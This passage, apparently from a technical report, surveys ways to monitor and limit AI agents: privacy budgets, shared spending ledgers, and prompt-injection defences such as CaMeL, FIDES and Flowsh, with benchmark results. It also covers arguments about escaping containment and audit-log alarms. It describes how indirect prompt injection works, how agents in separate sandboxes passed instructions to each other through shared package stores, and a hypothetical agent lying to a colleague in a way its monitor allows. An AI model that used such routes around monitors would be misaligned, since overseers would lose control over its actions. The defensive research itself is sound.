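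To show this, they linked the rebuilt records to commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and inferred each named person's race and ethnicity. They compared the results with two ways of guessing. The right-hand column of the table covers people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, who share their sex and age group with no one else there, and whose block has only one possible reconstruction.

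| Method of inferring race and ethnicity | Correct, all proposed matches | Correct, people who stand out in their block |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt census records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The first column supports the critics, since guessing the most common answer did slightly better than the reconstruction over the whole population. All three figures in that column are low partly because only 37% of the entries in the commercial lists agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. In the second column, the most common answer is wrong almost by definition, so the random guess is the fairer comparison. The reconstruction was right more than four times as often as the random guess. With more accurate lists, the attack produced proposed matches for 2.4 million of the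 3.4 million people in this group, and about 95.2% of those matches were correct.

Abowd and colleagues explain the difference by asking whether an attacker could make the same inference if the person had never answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are White, so an attacker who uses this county-wide figure to guess that a particular resident is White will usually be right, whether or not that resident took part. But if someone is the only Asian resident of a block, the tables reveal that person's race only because they filled in the form. In *The counterfactual framework in Jarmin et al. is not a measure*, Muralidhar, Ruggles and colleagues reject this kind of comparison as a measure of the risk to respondents.

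Critics also point to the lack of real victims. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, there is no documented case of anyone outside the Census Bureau using census data to reveal an identified person's responses. This is some evidence that few people have tried, but only weak evidence that nobody has, because someone who privately rebuilt records from public tables would leave no trace.

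### A privacy budget

Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what answers can reveal about any one record, is also based on the test of leaving one person out. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork notes that people usually blame a loss of privacy on a failure to control who gets information, where it flows or how it is used. Differential privacy addresses a problem that remains when all those controls work.

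The definition concerns a procedure *M* that includes some randomness, such as a count with random noise. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

ε (epsilon) bounds the privacy loss. When it is close to zero, e^ε is close to 1, and each output is almost as likely with one database as with the other. An attacker who sees the output therefore learns very little about the record that differs between them.

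Counts are the simplest case. Changing one supplier's record changes a count by at most 1. The answer satisfies the definition if the agent adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the average error is ten suppliers, which matters little in a count of 900 but makes a count of 12 useless.

The basic composition rule bounds the total privacy loss from several answers. If one answer has privacy loss ε₁ and a second, with fresh noise, has privacy loss ε₂, the pair has privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This is because the probability of getting a particular pair of answers is the product of two probabilities. Changing one record can multiply the first by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can multiply their product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The rule also holds when the attacker chooses the second question after getting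 the first answer.

Suppose the company sets a total budget of 1 for the discount list, and each question uses 0.1 of it. The last column below shows the most a colleague could learn about one supplier if they already know about all the others and start from even odds that this one gives a discount.

| Questions answered | Budget spent | Largest change in odds | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
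| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 62.2% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.72 times | 73.1% |

The monitor blocks the eleventh question, even though it is no more intrusive than the first. Without the budget, the noise would give little protection, because a colleague could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, cutting the typical error from about ten suppliers to about one.

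Like noninterference, differential privacy is defined by comparing two cases, so a monitor that observes a single run cannot check it. The designers therefore make the comparison in advance, by proving how much privacy loss each kind of question can cause. The monitor then only has to add up the losses and stop at the limit.

Once the budget runs out, the company must stop answering questions about that list or accept a weaker guarantee. If it resets the budget every month, the total after a year is 12, and e^12 is more than 160,000. Proctor and Neumann's objection to slow covert channels therefore applies here too.

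The Census Bureau protected the 2020 census with a system based on differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues tested the system by applying it to the 2010 data and repeating their attack. For people who stand out in their block, the share of correct inferences fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about the same as random guessing. Swapping half of all households to new locations, a much stronger version of the old method, still left the share at 76.4%. Ruggles and Van Riper object that the new system adds error to every count below the state level, which makes the census less useful for social, economic and health research. Abowd and colleagues reply that the figures remain accurate enough for redrawing voting districts, the main use the law requires.

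### Adding up cash

US banking law applies an aggregate limit to cash, which is much easier to add up. A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If the rule covered only single transactions, a customer could avoid it by making several smaller ones. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, as in force in August 2026, therefore requires banks to treat multiple cash transactions as one if they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, and deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

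Three deposits of $4,000 at three branches on the same day therefore require a report, but only if the bank "has knowledge" that they belong to the same person. If the branches don't share records well enough to connect the deposits, or if the customer sends friends whom the bank can't link to the customer, the bank may never add up the deposits.

The rule also counts only one day's deposits at a time, so someone who deposits $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday doesn't reach the threshold on either day. A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) makes it an offence to structure transactions in order to evade the reports. A monitor can't apply this rule, because the deposits of someone who splits $12,000 to avoid a report can look identical to those of a shop that lawfully deposits the $6,000 it takes in each day. Investigators and courts can apply it because they may look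 at evidence of purpose after the fact.

The aggregation rule produces a report but doesn't block the money, so its effect depends on what people do with the report. The right threshold is also a policy question. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the US Treasury was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

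### Shared limits for software agents

An AI agent can divide up its work faster than any bank customer can, because it can hand parts of a task to other agents. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) propose a model called AGAC ("agentic access control") that accounts for this. It starts from the premise that a list of permitted tools is the wrong way to describe authority. Permission to use a mail program, for example, doesn't specify which mail the agent may access.

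AGAC instead describes authority as a set of effects. Each effect consists of an action (such as reading, disclosing or spending), its target and, where relevant, the recipients and the amount. Before a task starts, the agent receives a grant that lists the effects it may produce. Each tool has an "effect contract", a signed list of every effect a given call might have. The monitor allows a call only if all of those effects are in the grant. In the office, a grant could allow disclosing a payment summary to the accounts team, and the monitor would refuse a message sending it to anyone else.

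This check still evaluates one call at a time. Even when the monitor examines a whole plan in advance, it combines the effects into a set, which contains each item only once, so a plan that buys the same printer twice has the same set of effects as a plan that buys it once. Wei and Xiong give a similar example in which two agents each have permission for one purchase and together will buy two.

AGAC uses a ledger that all the agents on a task share. It requires atomic reservations, which means that the ledger checks the remaining budget and reserves part of it in one step that no other request can interrupt. If two agents try to buy a printer when only one is allowed, the first to ask gets the reservation and the second is refused. With a simple shared counter, both agents could see that nobody has bought a printer yet and go ahead.

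Wei and Xiong prove that if reservations are atomic and a task has a budget of *B* for one kind of effect, such as purchases, the number completed never exceeds *B*, however many agents share the work and however often they retry. The proof tracks the total of reserved and completed purchases. The ledger accepts a reservation only if this total stays within *B*, and completing a purchase moves it from "reserved" to "completed" without changing the total. A retry carries the same identifying key as the original attempt, so the ledger doesn't count it again and a shop that honours the key doesn't fill the order twice.

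The theorem assumes that reservations are atomic, that agents stop spending when the ledger is unavailable, and that services either recognise repeated requests or let the company find out what happened to each one. If an order goes out and no confirmation comes back, the ledger must treat the money as spent until someone finds out whether the order went through. The theorem does not cover a shop that accepts a cancellation and ships the printer anyway. The paper specifies the model and does not measure a deployed system, so the proof shows only that the design works if engineers can meet these conditions.

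Other designs need similar assumptions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history and a budget for each session so that it can reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system makes decisions one at a time. Zhou and Zhang also note that methods that check relationships between calls work only for calls the monitor observes.

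Even a perfect ledger limits only the total it tracks. If someone splits a goal into *n* tasks and each gets a fresh budget of *B*, the total can reach *n* × *B*. Wei and Xiong propose a rolling budget for the person or organisation behind the tasks, much like adding up activity across all of a bank's branches.

### What a total needs

An aggregate limit works only if the effect can be measured in units that add up across actions. Dollars and purchases can be added up, and differential privacy provides a unit for what noisy statistics reveal. Nobody has a comparable unit for what an ordinary email reveals or how much it influences its reader. The company can cap the number of messages, but one message can contain a whole price list while a hundred others contain nothing of interest. Even with money, a badly chosen total can hide the effect, as when a bank trader's offsetting trades make a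 large risk look small.

The system also has to connect each action to whoever is behind it. Banks do this using what they know about their customers. A company's software relies on accounts, but one person can have several and several people can share one. A privacy budget avoids much of this problem if the company sets one budget for the data instead of one for each person who asks. Ten colleagues who pool their answers then learn no more than one could alone, but a single colleague can use up the budget for everyone.

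Finally, everyone who can add to the total has to share one counter. The counter then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and when it fails, all the work that depends on it has to stop. The office could keep one ledger of write-offs for the agent and any agents that help it. It could not do the same for messages that reveal a rival supplier's prices to a negotiator, because it has no number to enter for them.

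## Tests of security architectures built for AI agents

A monitor can track which data went into a message and who may read that data, even though a message has no number for a ledger to record. Researchers have built several systems for AI agents on this idea and tested them on simulated office work with attackers present. Older designs fit agents poorly because agents choose their requests as they work. Agents also receive their tasks in ordinary language, so nobody knows the right permissions beforehand.

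### Turning a request into a policy

Suppose the manager tells the office agent to remind everyone who is late with a payment, except companies "we're in a dispute with". Before a monitor can enforce that instruction, someone has to turn it into rules about specific actions, such as which addresses the agent may write to. The rules have to change if a dispute ends halfway through the task. Instructions also have to be translated this way into AGAC's lists of permitted effects.

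*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a correct translation as one in which the sentence and the formal policy allow and forbid the same actions in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the sentence is ambiguous, so the paper names three open problems. First, words like "dispute" need definitions that software can look up. Second, any automatic comparison of the sentence with the policy will sometimes be wrong, so researchers need to find out whether restricting how people write either one would make the comparison reliable enough. Third, a tool that writes policies should come with a limit on how far its output can stray from the request. Existing tools typically have a language model write the policy and don't validate the result.

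People also state rules at a different level from the one where software enforces them. An operating system can control which files a browser opens, but only the browser can decide which website gets which cookie. An agent turns a broad request into file operations and network connections, with no layer in between that could apply a rule about disputes.

Agents also read text that outsiders wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the language model follows them as if they came from the user. The model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in data, because it often has to read a manual and do what it says.

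### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many tests of defences against prompt injection use AgentDojo, which simulates an office suite, a bank, the messaging service Slack and a travel-booking service. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Testers pair each task with every attacker goal from the same setting and plant the attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read. A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

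### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to have one language model act and another read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose the manager asks the agent to read a new invoice and tell the accounts team how much the company owes.

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a plan as a short program: open the invoice, extract the amount, send the amount to accounts.
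2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. To extract the amount, the interpreter passes the invoice to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable, which the privileged model never reads.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the call and the tags, and allows or refuses the call.

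If the supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to send out a customer list, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a step, a guarantee that Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. The supplier could still trick the quarantined model into reporting the wrong amount. The policies in step 4 can limit the damage, for example by blocking any payment whose amount came from an untrusted document.

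CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in these tests, but it also keeps agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded in an adapted run of CaMeL on AgentDojo. However, the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 under the rival design. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and tested five language models. Giving each agent CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Stronger models may cope better because CaMeL requires them to write a program for data they haven't seen.

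Those runs used no policies in step 4, so they leave out some of the task failures that the full design causes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

The guarantee for single agents also doesn't carry over to teams. In every attack that still succeeded in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent handled a piece of text as data and another received it as an instruction. When the researchers made the agents pass data separately from instructions, no attack succeeded, and completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

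Garby and colleagues argue more broadly that a guarantee based on tracking data holds only where the data is tracked. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used a proof assistant to prove that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

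CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before you finish". Because CaMeL's plan exists before the agent acts, Nikolaou and colleagues can check it in advance. Their software turns the plan into a finite-state machine and checks every path through it, much as the seL4 researchers reasoned about all the kernel's runs before anyone used it. The software simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

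### FIDES: labels checked before every tool call

A fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) lets the agent choose each step after it gets the previous result. Every piece of data carries a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

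When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable on unopened or ask a quarantined model about it. The design can also restrict an answer to yes or no, so that hostile text can influence the plan by only one bit, although the researchers left this feature out of their tests. Before each tool call, FIDES applies one or both of these rules, depending on the tool:

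- The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision and its inputs rest entirely on trusted data.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

FIDES guarantees "explicit secrecy", meaning that secret data never flows directly to where outsiders can observe it. Outsiders might still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, much like the rule "No Send after FileRead".

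They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o, a model that is now old. These are the shares of ordinary tasks completed with no attacker present:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

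In their own review, the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and none against FIDES with checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers judged to be scoring errors or harmless. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%.

The result of zero depends on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack would appear. A company labelling its own files would have to guess where attacks might appear.

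In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which FIDES had hidden as untrusted. The policy allowed the change because everything the agent had read was trusted, and the policy does not check whether a decision is a good one.

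Checking at every step can also make the models process much more text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares the two approaches for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Measured in tokens (short pieces of text), the extra text was 1.88 times the undefended agent's usage for a CaMeL-style design and 29.6 times for a FIDES-style one, which sends the whole history to the planning model again at every step.

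### Flowsh: labels in a command shell

CaMeL and FIDES work with tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as one that sends an email. Many agents also use a shell, a program that runs typed commands. One command can start other programs and read or change many files, so a monitor can't reliably predict its effects. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) describes Flowsh, which observes the effects as they happen.

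Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which network addresses it contacts. It combines the labels of these inputs into one label for the command. Flowsh holds the command's file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows it and otherwise asks the user. Ligatti and colleagues analysed this kind of delay. It doesn't work for network requests, which can't be undone, so Flowsh checks each one before sending it. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so the labels still apply in later sessions.

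The guarantee is that no monitored file change or network request that violates the policy takes effect without approval. Kim and colleagues tested it on 17 office-style tasks, 19 attacks built from those tasks, and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. They ran everything three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. In the attack runs, they assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model did once the hostile text had reached it. This assumption makes the test harder than the usual AgentDojo attack, and it means the result doesn't depend on how well this model resists manipulation.

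| Measure | Sandbox that allows everything | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Office tasks completed, without approvals | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approvals | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, without approvals | 77.9% | 61.8% |
| Successful attacks, without approvals | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

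Completed tasks took 17 to 34% longer with Flowsh and used 17 to 55% more tokens. Without approvals, the agent completed all 18 office runs that needed only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. An agent that handles outside mail would mostly face tasks involving untrusted data.

The results with approvals are a best case, because a simulated approver refused every request that an attack had influenced and granted all the others. Kim and colleagues say they have not verified whether the information Flowsh provides would help real people decide.

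### Eleven attacks on real products

Benchmark attacks are ones that researchers wrote for the purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead examines eleven attacks on real AI products and lists the security principles that each one violated. Its table gives these counts:

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow: sensitive data must not reach untrusted places | 11 |
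| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 |

Information flow appears in every row of the paper's table, which supports the approach behind CaMeL, FIDES and Flowsh. The exact counts are less informative because the researchers chose the cases themselves and classified them in hindsight, and for at least two attacks the text includes violations that are missing from the table.

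Knowing which principle was violated also doesn't mean anyone can apply it well. A language model mixes all its inputs, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries every input's labels. After enough steps, every piece of data may carry every label, which makes the labels useless. The paper calls this label explosion. Someone then has to authorise exceptions to get work done, and the paper describes doing that securely as a longstanding challenge.

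### Whether containment can hold a capable model

One of the two objections the paper answers is that better-trained models will make these systems unnecessary. Results on the AgentDojo benchmark seem to support this. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with no added defence resisted all 949 attacks, whereas 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. But they warn that the result may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, because in a large study, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

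The position paper replies that a model's behaviour can vary between runs and can change when an attacker alters the input, while a reference monitor checks each action against a stated rule. The damage a failure could do also grows as agents get more access, even though safeguards and training have made failures less likely, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A low attack success rate is therefore not enough for an agent with access to important systems.

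The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable model will escape any container. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester of GPT 5.6-Cyber who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps software apart from the real one) has too many exploitable parts to contain such an agent. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), raises a different problem. Agents in separate sandboxes had left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that agents could use email, Slack and shared documents in the same way.

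*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures come from poor implementation. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, for example, mediation was incomplete because a package service could make unauthorised outside requests on the agents' behalf. The paper adds that people can inspect an explicit policy and tighten it step by step. If enforcement works correctly, removing a permission never allows a previously blocked action.

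This reply works fairly well for the virtual machine. Anderson had required a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and an off-the-shelf virtual machine is much too large for that. The record of seL4's verified code suggests that a much smaller trusted base can have far fewer flaws. But a kernel doesn't provide package downloads, web access or mail, and the paper concedes that containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

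The reply is also hard to refute, because after any escape someone can say that mediation was incomplete. A fairer test would define the boundary in advance and then have a capable model attack the monitor itself. AgentDojo doesn't do this, and neither do the 19 attacks on Flowsh, which tried to change protected files or send out private data.

Green's example of email is harder to answer. If the agent needs email for its job, complete mediation means only that the monitor checks every message, and the monitor can still let through one that changes what the recipient does. Separating instructions from data helps if the recipient is another agent that also separates them, but not if the recipient is a person.

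Narrower permissions close some of these channels. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. In its example, an agent's permissions limited which service it could call but not which customer's reservation it could act on. A rule that names the customer would prevent this without blocking the service.

### When nobody is attacking the agent

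In all these security tests, an outsider tries to mislead an agent that would otherwise do its job. The tests provide good evidence about resistance to that kind of manipulation, at least for the attacks and labels they used. They provide much less evidence about an agent that itself pursues an unwanted goal through calls the policy allows.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan, and control-flow integrity keeps the agent to it. If the model includes a harmful step of its own accord, only the policies can stop it, and Peters-Gill and colleagues used no policies in their runs. In FIDES, a decision based only on trusted data satisfies the rule on consequential actions whatever the model's goal, so only the rule about permitted readers can still block a harmful action.

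The policy in the Flowsh tests was looser, allowing a network request if everything the command had drawn on was trusted or if the recipient was allowed to read the data. An agent that had read only trusted files could therefore send them anywhere, even if they were private. Kim and colleagues note that dropping the exception for trusted data would also catch leaks that start with the model itself. They expect this could lead to more approval requests and fewer tasks completed without help, but they did not test it.

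Labels can still block some messages that the access matrix would allow. If the company marks each supplier's prices as readable only by the accounts team, FIDES's rule on readers would stop the office agent from sending those prices to an employee who is negotiating with a rival supplier, whatever the agent's reason. But the agent could instead falsely tell the negotiator that the rival supplier often delivers late. The monitor would allow that message because it contains no restricted data and goes to someone the agent may write to.

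## Measurements of logs and alarms

The system records the office agent's false message about the rival supplier in the audit log. The company can catch the lie afterwards only if the log is complete and unaltered, and someone reads the message and acts on it. Architecture can make alterations detectable, but it can't make anyone act on what the log contains. It can also prevent gaps in the record of everything that passes through the monitor, if the company accepts that work stops whenever the log fails.

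### Detecting altered records

The access matrix stops the agent from changing old log entries, but an intruder who takes over the machine could edit the file directly. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. When the system adds record *n*, it uses a hash function *H* to compute a digest *d* from the new record and the previous digest:

*d*ₙ = *H*(*d*ₙ₋₁, record *n*)

Each digest therefore depends on every earlier record. If an intruder changes record 500 in a log of 1,000, digest 500 and all the later ones no longer match. The intruder could recompute those digests too, so an auditor needs a copy of the latest digest stored somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as another organisation's server.

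An intruder can change the newest log records before the system protects them. According to the abstract of *HardLog* (2022, listed in the bibliography of the research network CPS-VO), sending every record to secure storage immediately would slow a machine down too much, so existing audit systems protect records in batches, for example after tens of seconds. HardLog uses a separate audit device to shorten this delay.

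An auditor has to recompute much of a hash chain to check one record in it. A Merkle tree makes the check faster. The system hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and so on until one digest, the root, remains. In a log of about a million records, 20 digests can prove that a particular record is present, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so an auditor can verify that the log is append-only.

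Certificate Transparency applies this method to the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. If a certificate authority, a company that issues these certificates, gives one to the wrong party, that party may be able to impersonate a website. Public logs let website owners look for certificates they never requested. Under *RFC 9162*, the standard for version 2.0, anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the log includes it. An operator's failure to provide the proof is evidence of a fault or misconduct. An operator might also show different people different versions of the log, but according to an earlier draft by Laurie, those people can detect this by comparing roots and consistency proofs.

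Like the signature on a policy, these checks don't establish that the content is right, because a hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones.

### Full and overloaded logs

The rule that the agent must log every invoice it opens is not a safety property unless the monitor has to store a record before letting the agent open an invoice. But with that requirement, the monitor has to refuse every invoice when the log is full or broken, so the company must choose between stopping work and losing records.

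Security standards mostly let each organisation choose how to respond when logging fails. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces NIST's rule, which requires an organisation to alert designated people within a set time and then take further action of its own choosing, such as overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system or no longer generating records. Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* reproduces a stricter option, which calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or reduced service unless the organisation has another way to keep logging.

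Settings for particular products also differ. Tenable's *CCI 000140*, a list of configuration checks, includes macOS settings that shut the computer down when auditing fails and a requirement that the database program PostgreSQL be able to overwrite its oldest audit records. CIP's *CR2.10 Response to audit process failure*, written for an industrial computing platform, recommends ample storage and a warning when the log is nearly full, which make it less likely that the system will have to shut down or overwrite records.

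A log with plenty of space can still lose records if programs generate events faster than the logging software can process them. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in audit frameworks, the software that records what programs do. According to the paper's slides, when one program creates a heavy load, a framework may drop events or slow the system down. The dropped events may come from a different program than the one that caused the load.

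Speed is also a problem for audit systems built to withstand an intruder who controls the operating system. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) concluded that recent designs of this kind do not provide enough information for an investigation, because their logging is too inefficient to generate entries for the vast majority of attack events.

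As a defence, Jiang and colleagues propose resource isolation, which keeps one program from using up the logging capacity that others need. Suppose a log can store 1,000 records per second from ten programs. The system could reserve 50 per second for each program and let them share the other 500. A runaway program could then use at most 550, and the other nine would keep their 50 each. The system would still have to slow the runaway program down or lose some of its records. In the office, the company could store the monitor's records separately from the agent's notes, so that no number of notes could displace the record of what the agent requested.

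*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 high-severity alerts at a major internet company and found that lost log data was one of the main reasons investigations failed. Log data can be lost when collection is unreliable, compression discards details, or intruders remove traces. The study deliberately included many alerts that the company's existing tool had handled poorly, so its results don't show how often records go missing overall.

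### Why most alarms can be false

Even in a public, tamper-evident log, entries can go unnoticed for a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina CA issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company learned of them from outside reports and found no evidence of misuse. Cloudflare runs Certificate Transparency logs itself. In iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, the company explains that its system failed to raise alerts for certificates of this type, and that it had not set up enough filtering to use such alerts.

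Filtering matters because nobody can read a million records a day. Software has to pick out the suspicious ones and raise an alarm, and how often an alarm is right depends on the base rate. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through an example with a few tens of workstations that produce 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 records are intrusive and 999,980 are harmless. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is right:

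Pr[intrusion | alarm] = (*b* × *t*) / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate (20 in a million), *t* is the share of intrusive records that set off an alarm, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless records that set one off. If a detector catches every intrusive record (*t* = 1) and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises 20 correct alarms and about 10 false ones per million records, so about two-thirds of its alarms are correct.

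| Intrusive records detected | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about one alarm in fifty is correct, even though the detector catches every intrusive record. Missing 30% of the intrusive records lowers the share of correct alarms much less than a tenfold rise in the false-alarm rate does. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly.

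Combining records reduces the work but not the proportion of false alarms. If software groups every ten related records into one event, the example has 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day and two correct ones. Axelsson expected that by this point no one would care when the alarm went off.

The inputs to this example are assumed rather than measured. Several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for it, but the best came close to the required level. Axelsson therefore wrote that proving detectors could never meet the standard remained as hard as proving they could. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, still describes the low base rate as a primary cause of alert fatigue, in which people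 stop responding properly because they get too many alerts.

### Alarm counts in real organisations

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and decides which alarms need action. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in SOCs and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's description of the alarms, not from a count. One survey respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found one in 50 of every 200.

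Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the "false positives" were benign triggers, in which a detection rule correctly matches activity that turns out to be legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is a database command for deleting a table. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The analyst needs to know what the business sells to recognize these alarms as benign, so a better detector of the same pattern would not fix the problem.

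Later studies counted the alerts themselves. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications (*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*). Teuwen and Zambon obtained data on two customers of a commercial security operations centre, an educational institution and an IT company (*Ruling the Unruly*, 2025). Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues collected a week of alerts from one detection tool in a company's network and simulated an attack during that week (*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, 2026).

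| Study | Period | Alerts | Successful attacks or reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2018 to 2022 | 115.6 million | 11 |
| Teuwen and Zambon | 390 days since June 2022 | about 30 million | 42 |
| Uetz and colleagues | 1 week | 15,060 | 1 simulated attack |

The supercomputing centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and had nine people in its security operations centre. If all nine spent eight hours a day on alerts, at one minute each, they would get through 4,320. Since 2020 the centre has automatically blocked the addresses involved in some alerts. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% were failed attempts.

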